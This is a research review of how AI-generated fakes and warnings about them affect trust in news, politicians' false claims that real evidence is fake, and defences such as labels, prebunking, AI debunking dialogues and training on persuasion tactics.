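Just learning what AI can do seems to make people more suspicious of news, whether true or false. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 897 Canadians in which one group watched a two-minute video about using AI to make a false news story. This group had 16% higher odds of calling a news item fake than people who saw no video, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. They were no better at telling true from false, because they doubted genuine items as well. If 950 of every 1,000 stories a person sees are true, 4 points of extra suspicion means rejecting 38 more true stories and only 2 more false ones. The effect is uncertain, because a second analysis of the same answers found no reliable difference between the groups.

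Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested the effect of wrongly telling people that a particular video is fake. Participants watched an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe, and rated his guilt from −3 to 3. The average was 2.18 among people who saw the unaltered video without a warning, and 1.29 among people who had first read that it was a deepfake. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average to 1.49, though it did not make people significantly more likely to call this video fake. But in another experiment, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating a burger, the false warning made no detectable difference. Each group had only about 40 to 60 people.

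### What politicians gain by crying fake

The main evidence on whether politicians escape blame comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments run with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some watched a short video of the remark and others read a transcript. In most of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely called the story misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of the false claim, one stressing that nobody can know what is true any more and the other blaming political opponents.

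When politicians falsely called a written report fake, their support rose by 0.17 standard deviations if they stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 if they blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people refused to support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician called the report fake. Even voters from the other party became more favourable towards the politician.

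Video evidence was much harder to deny. In three of four tests, calling a real video a deepfake did not significantly raise support. In the other, run in November 2022, a claim that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021, so the tactic may work better as people learn about the technology. But the later experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been more willing to side with their party.

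Politicians could always deny having said something, so the liar's dividend should be measured against a plain denial rather than silence. One of the five experiments made this comparison, using written reports. Claiming misinformation was more effective than apologizing by 0.10 SD, but more effective than a plain denial by only 0.06 SD, a difference that could be due to chance. The reported *p*-value implies a plausible range for that difference of about −0.03 to 0.15. Most of the benefit may therefore be what a liar could always have gained from a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues add that plain denials might work better now than they used to, which their experiment can't test.

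The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, perhaps because only 23% to 33% of people trusted the media to begin with. They also did not consistently reduce belief that the politician had made the remark. That belief fell from 44% to about 35% when the question was clearest, but the earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant change. Some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back without being persuaded that the story was false.

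A later experiment found a large benefit to politicians from denying that a real video is genuine. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, supposedly because of drink. The politician scored about 4.2 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability after calling the video a deepfake, and about 3.0 after apologising. Participants' trust in the media did not differ between the two responses.

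This does not overturn the earlier result, because nobody in the German experiment saw a politician stay silent or simply deny being drunk. An apology confirms the accusation, so the gap may mostly reflect the damage done by confessing. The researchers' own analysis supports this reading, since people's belief that the video was fake explained only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference.

### Real denials

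Politicians dismissed real recordings as fake before generative AI was common. In 2017 Jim Fouts, a mayor in Michigan, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. AI has since made such denials more plausible, but they don't always work. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two recordings as fabricated. In them, he seemed to accuse his own party of corruption. Independent experts judged one of them genuine, and within weeks he had lost the finance ministry. That July the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a recording that investigators later showed to be authentic. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), people trusted his denial less than they trusted a post that contained a deepfake.

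These cases probably understate how well the tactic works, because they leave out politicians whose false denials were never exposed.

In the most serious case, which did not require anyone to lie, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup in January 2019 after rumours that a video in which the president, Ali Bongo, looked healthy was a deepfake. Nobody has shown that the video was fake. Schiff and colleagues say the allegation helped to provoke the coup, but Bongo had been abroad for months after a stroke, and the soldiers might have acted anyway.

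### Why doubt can help a newspaper

If people can't tell what is real, they might give up on the news or rely more on a source they trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, 94% of them subscribers, each took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. In one, readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify which pictures AI had generated. In the other, they saw similar pictures, all real, and had to say where they had been taken. Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the other.

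The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations (SD). It lowered trust in each of six outlets and platforms by around 0.05 SD, and an index of trust in all six by almost 0.1 SD. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also fell, but only by 0.02 from an average of about 2.9 out of 3, which is equivalent to one reader in fifty moving down one step on the scale.

Yet the readers who had taken the AI quiz used the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 participants the researchers could follow online, they made 2.5% more visits than the comparison group over the next three days. That difference faded over the following weeks, but a gap in subscriptions grew. After five months, about 4.1% of subscribers in the comparison group had cancelled, compared with 2.9% of those who had taken the AI quiz. With about 3,100 people in each group, the gap is roughly 37 cancellations,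 so the estimate is imprecise.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and value a source by how much more accurate it is than the alternatives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a newspaper gets 5 stories in 100 wrong and an anonymous account gets 20 wrong. AI fakes add 10 errors to the account's total but only 5 to the newspaper's, because its staff check pictures before printing them. The newspaper now gets 10 stories wrong, so readers are right to trust it less. But its advantage over the account has grown from 15 errors to 20, so they also have more reason to pay for it.

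Another possible explanation is that the quiz, which came from the newspaper itself, worked partly as an advertisement for the newspaper's expertise. The result comes from people who already had a news source they trusted, and only the heavy readers among them made more visits after the AI quiz. Someone who trusts no newspaper has no such source to turn to when doubt rises, and might stop following the news. The fall in trust may not last, since a follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on trust or on concern about misinformation.

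### Fakes that viewers see through

A fake can also damage its target when viewers know it is fake. In their first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed 75 people a deepfake of the official confessing to the bribe, after telling them it was fake. Of the 52 who accepted this, 54% still relied on the video to conclude that he was guilty. Among people who saw a version in which background noise drowned out the confession, only 12% reached that conclusion from the video.

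However, the official was fictional, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Participants also knew nothing else about him. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 people each and again found that a warning only partly removed a deepfake's effect. But they also used an invented case, where the video was the only evidence against a politician accused of a hit-and-run.

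Experiments with real politicians are more convincing. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study of more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands by Michael Hameleers and colleagues. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathised with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. Most viewers found this hard to believe, but they thought less of her afterwards, and the drop was largest among her supporters. A fact-check made the video even less believable but did not repair her reputation. Most of the damage had gone by the end of the week. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, also found that a deepfake hurt opinions of a politician even though participants rated it low in credibility.

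A full explanation may do more to undo the harm from a fake than a short warning. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes about invented scandals gave some people false memories and in some cases made them less willing to vote for the politician targeted. After the researchers explained the deception, a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text.

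This kind of harm isn't new. Cartoonists and impressionists have long shaped opinions of politicians without fooling people. AI lets campaigns do the same cheaply, using the politician's own face. A disclaimer on an advertisement like those about James Talarico therefore may not fully protect the politician. However, damage that fades within a week matters mainly at the end of a campaign.

### Was trust already falling?

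Trust in the news was falling long before people could generate pictures from text prompts. In Gallup's US polls, the share of people with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 34% in the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Toff and Simon (2023) described trust in news as already low in many places.

The American figure then fell further, to 28% in 2025. This 6-point fall over three years was faster than the long-run average, but it is not clear evidence of a new cause, because the same figure fell 8 points in 2016 alone and had more than recovered by 2018. In the Reuters Institute's surveys of several dozen countries, average trust in news stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025, while AI images and videos were spreading widely.

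In the German experiment, the AI quiz lowered trust in a typical outlet by 0.05 SD. The fall in Americans' trust in the media from 34% to 28% is about 0.13 SD. As a rough estimate, AI could therefore account for about two-fifths of the fall if every American had reacted like the German readers and the effect had never faded. Repeated reminders might have a larger effect than one quiz, but Americans who already distrust the media have less trust to lose.

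Even that share would not be due to deepfakes alone. The German readers lost trust because a newspaper showed them how hard fakes are to spot, and the Canadians became suspicious after watching a university's video. No propagandist had to deceive either group first, so some of the distrust that people blame on AI fakes may come from warnings about them.

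## Do labels, corrections and AI fact-checking offset the harm?

Warnings about fakes may also make people doubt genuine news, so a defence against misinformation has to lower belief in false claims without lowering belief in true ones. To judge whether it offsets the harm AI does, we also need to measure both in the same way, by how much they influence each person and how many people they reach.

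### Labels

One common proposal is to label AI-generated content. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some people saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw a label saying a human expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label.

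The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or how likely they were to share it, even though 92% of participants said they had believed the label.

The AI label described the model as an expert trained in US policy, which may have been too flattering to put anyone off. The researchers had also corrected errors in the messages and avoided the most divisive issues, so readers had little to object to. A plainer label on a cruder message might have a larger effect. The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

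But even a label that everyone notices and believes only identifies where a text came from, not whether it is true. Suppose that AI wrote 200 of every 1,000 posts, and that 10% of both AI and human posts are false. If labels marked exactly those 200 posts, readers who distrusted them would reject 180 true posts and 20 false ones, and the other 80 false posts would have no label. In the Community Notes data from X, a perfect AI label would have missed more than four-fifths of the misleading images and videos.

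Labels make more sense for realistic pictures and recordings, because these aren't evidence that an event happened if AI made them. But many viewers of a deepfaked confession still held it against the person shown after accepting that it was fake, so a label may not undo all the damage.

### Corrections before the fact

The broadest review of defences comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the panel combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. It found that labels slightly reduced the credibility of misinformation on average, but the results varied widely. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the panel, add in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that a badly designed label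 can backfire.

The most consistent defence was what the panel calls preventive corrective information, which people get before they see anything misleading. It is usually a short explanation of how AI produces content and makes mistakes, or a reminder to think about accuracy. It lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 SD, or about 4 to 11 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. AI-written messages and conversations produce shifts of roughly the same size.

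That comparison makes the defence look too strong, because people can find false content less credible without getting better at telling true from false. They may believe less of everything, as the Canadians did after watching a video about AI-written news. Valenzuela and Herasimenka also acknowledge that most of the experiments were done in controlled conditions and nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe.

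The panel also found that AI-generated text has become more credible in more recent studies, while deepfakes and other visual fakes have become less credible. Valenzuela and Herasimenka conclude that text is now the more pressing danger, and that people often find false AI-written text more believable than the truth. But participants in the 27-country survey of news about Ukraine found true items much more believable than false ones, whether AI or a person had written them.

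The trend is also hard to interpret. Newer studies used better models, but also different claims, participants and questions, so the models may not explain the whole change. People now find visual fakes less credible, but in detection tests they still do little better than chance on images, which suggests that they may have become more suspicious of real pictures too.

### Debunking by conversation

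AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. Research on this began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted.

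The method has since worked on beliefs with strong political or religious roots. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to the model reduced their confidence in those claims more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. The firmest believers changed most, though their confidence also had the most room to drop. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) assigned 1,224 believers to talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to one of two control conditions, and reports that talking to Claude reduced belief substantially.

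Believing that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 people in which debunking worked equally well whether the researchers presented the source as an AI or a human expert. In a separate study, labels on policy messages made no difference either, so readers in both studies seem to have responded mainly to the arguments.

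*Just the Facts* provides the most useful recent measurement because it included a comparison group and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its 903 participants all believed or were undecided about a conspiracy theory, and their average belief was about 81 out of 100.

| What people did | Fall in belief (points) | Believers who ended up leaning against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their theory with the model | 14.6 | 23.1% |
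| Read one message from it about their theory | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Talked to it about something unrelated | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Compared with an unrelated conversation, debunking lowered belief by about 13 points, or 0.88 SD. In SD terms, this is far larger than other effects of AI persuasion, partly because the study admitted only people who rated their belief at 50 or above, which kept the SD of their starting answers to about 15. With an SD of 25, the same 13 points would be 0.53 SD.

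Points are therefore the fairer unit here, and measured in points, AI debunks about as well as it misleads. GPT-4o raised belief by 12 to 14 points when it argued for conspiracy theories. The participants in that test were unsure about their theory, while most in *Just the Facts* were convinced of theirs, which makes the debunking result somewhat more impressive.

### Who would have that conversation?

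Debunking has to pass the same exposure test as persuasion. The participants in *Just the Facts* were paid, and hardly any of them walked out. Only 5% of those assigned to discuss their theory left before the final question. People who are sure that the moon landing was faked have no obvious reason to spend their own time hearing a chatbot disagree. If 20 of every 1,000 believers did so and each moved by 13 points, the average belief among all 1,000 would fall by

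0.02 × 13 = 0.26 points.

A platform could get round this by showing the single message to people who had not asked for it. That message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). If 300 of the 1,000 believers read it and moved by 10 points each, the average across all 1,000 would fall by 3 points. That is still optimistic, because unpaid readers can scroll past. The model also wrote each message after the person had explained what they believed and why, and a platform would have to work that out from their posts.

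People may also run into a correction by accident when they ask a chatbot about a rumour. The popular chatbots reject old election conspiracy theories, even when the user seems to believe them. This has led some writers to wonder whether AI might calm public debate instead of inflaming it. Kotran (2026) answers "Definitely maybe" in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*

The doubt is reasonable, because some of the AI answers that people see most often are less reliable. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam found that the summaries at the top of Google's search results reinforce some conspiracy theories (*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, 2026). Someone who has overheard a rumour about "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, may search for the term and read only the summary. So many people see these summaries that, even if only a small share are bad, the bad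 ones could reach more people than all the debunking conversations combined.

### Warning people about the chatbot

A simpler defence is to warn people before they talk to a model. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side.

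The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Adding which side the model would argue made no detectable difference. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, which looks more modest but is still a good result for a few sentences of text.

People's general trust in AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people against political persuasion without putting them off AI altogether. But the experiments did not test whether people who have read the warning would also resist an accurate correction.

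AI corrections may persuade people less when they think the AI is biased against their party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Among people who had read nothing beforehand, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed and seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. In the first group, 34.4% gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% in the second.

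These people wrote more and argued back more, but they were also 0.20 SD less willing to have another such conversation. Accusations of bias could therefore reduce the reach of AI corrections as well as their effect. Politicians such as Donald Trump, who has often called AI "woke", already make such accusations.

A warning that weakens good and bad arguments equally helps only if people hear more bad ones. For example, if 100 conversations would each move someone by 8 points, 5 towards a falsehood and 95 towards the truth, halving every effect would prevent 20 points of harmful movement and 380 points of useful movement. The warning could therefore do net harm on a mostly accurate chatbot. It would be useful on a propagandist's chatbot, but the propagandist would not install it.

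Orchinik and Rand's warning may well weaken accurate corrections less than an accusation of partisan bias does. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a milder message, about biases that have no particular political direction and that AI companies try to correct. People who read it were more open to persuasion than those who read the partisan versions. Researchers could test the warning's effect on corrections by randomly assigning both whether people see it and whether the model argues for something true or false.

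Longer training can also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a 15-minute exercise in which people played the role of a model being trained made them less susceptible to persuasive AI. It also improved their AI literacy, but neither that improvement nor their trust in AI explained the drop in susceptibility.

### Teaching people the tricks

Fact-checkers need time to investigate a new claim, but the tactics people use to make false claims persuasive change much less than the claims themselves. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to identify the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of the claims.

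They then tested whether knowing these tactics helps people tell true claims from false ones. They randomly assigned 749 Americans to one of four briefings or to none. The full briefing described the tactics, let people practise on three claims, and reminded them that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 AI-written false ones, from 1 to 7. The main measure was the gap between each person's average ratings of the true and false claims.

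The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points (0.15 SD) compared with no briefing, which could easily be due to chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on subjects people said had been unfamiliar to them, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.80, and made almost no difference on familiar ones. Help with unfamiliar claims would be useful, but people reported their familiarity after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers. A reminder to think about accuracy, one of the defences that did well in the panel's review, had no detectable effect here.

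More encouragingly, the average rating of true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, so the training did not make people cynical. Most defences either make people doubt true claims too or have not been tested for this. The briefings on tactics did take more effort, since 85% of people finished them, compared with 92% for the others, and unpaid people would presumably be less patient.

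Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to GPT-4o-mini, which rated claims about events after its training while playing various American adults. The full briefing widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims by 1.29 points, more than five times the gain in people. Some of that larger gain may reflect the model's lower starting point. Without a briefing, it ranked a true claim above a false one 68% of the time, compared with 76% for people. With the full briefing, the figures were about 81% for the model and 80% for people.

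### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Propagandists can also use the playbook. When Guo and colleagues gave it to a model that was writing false claims, simulated readers rated the results 0.26 points more believable. Briefing those readers lowered their ratings of all the false claims by 0.60 points on average, which more than cancelled the gain. Even the most believable AI-written claims scored lower than false and misleading claims that had circulated about the same events. However, the test involved no human readers. It also measured only belief in false claims, so some of the drop could be general suspicion.

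The evidence suggests that conversations with AI are slightly more useful for correcting false beliefs than for spreading them. Models can move beliefs about as far in either direction, but a model limited to accurate arguments debunks conspiracy theories about as well as one without that limit, and is much worse at promoting them. Corrections also have an advantage in reach for now, because the most popular chatbots already argue against well-known falsehoods, while a propagandist has to build a chatbot or pay people to talk to one. That advantage would disappear if the owner of a popular chatbot decided to use it to spread falsehoods.

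Attackers have the advantage in social media feeds because a fake video can spread unchecked to millions of people who didn't seek it out. Labels do little to counter persuasive text, and corrections that work best in advance are hard to deliver for unforeseen events. AI can write corrections faster than human fact-checkers, but people may still not read them.

Both judgements rest mainly on survey experiments with paid participants. When Velez and colleagues tested AI persuasion in people's everyday chatbot use, most of its effect disappeared, and the same might happen with debunking. Nobody seems to have tested this by having a chatbot correct false claims that users raise in everyday use, then checking months later what those users believe.
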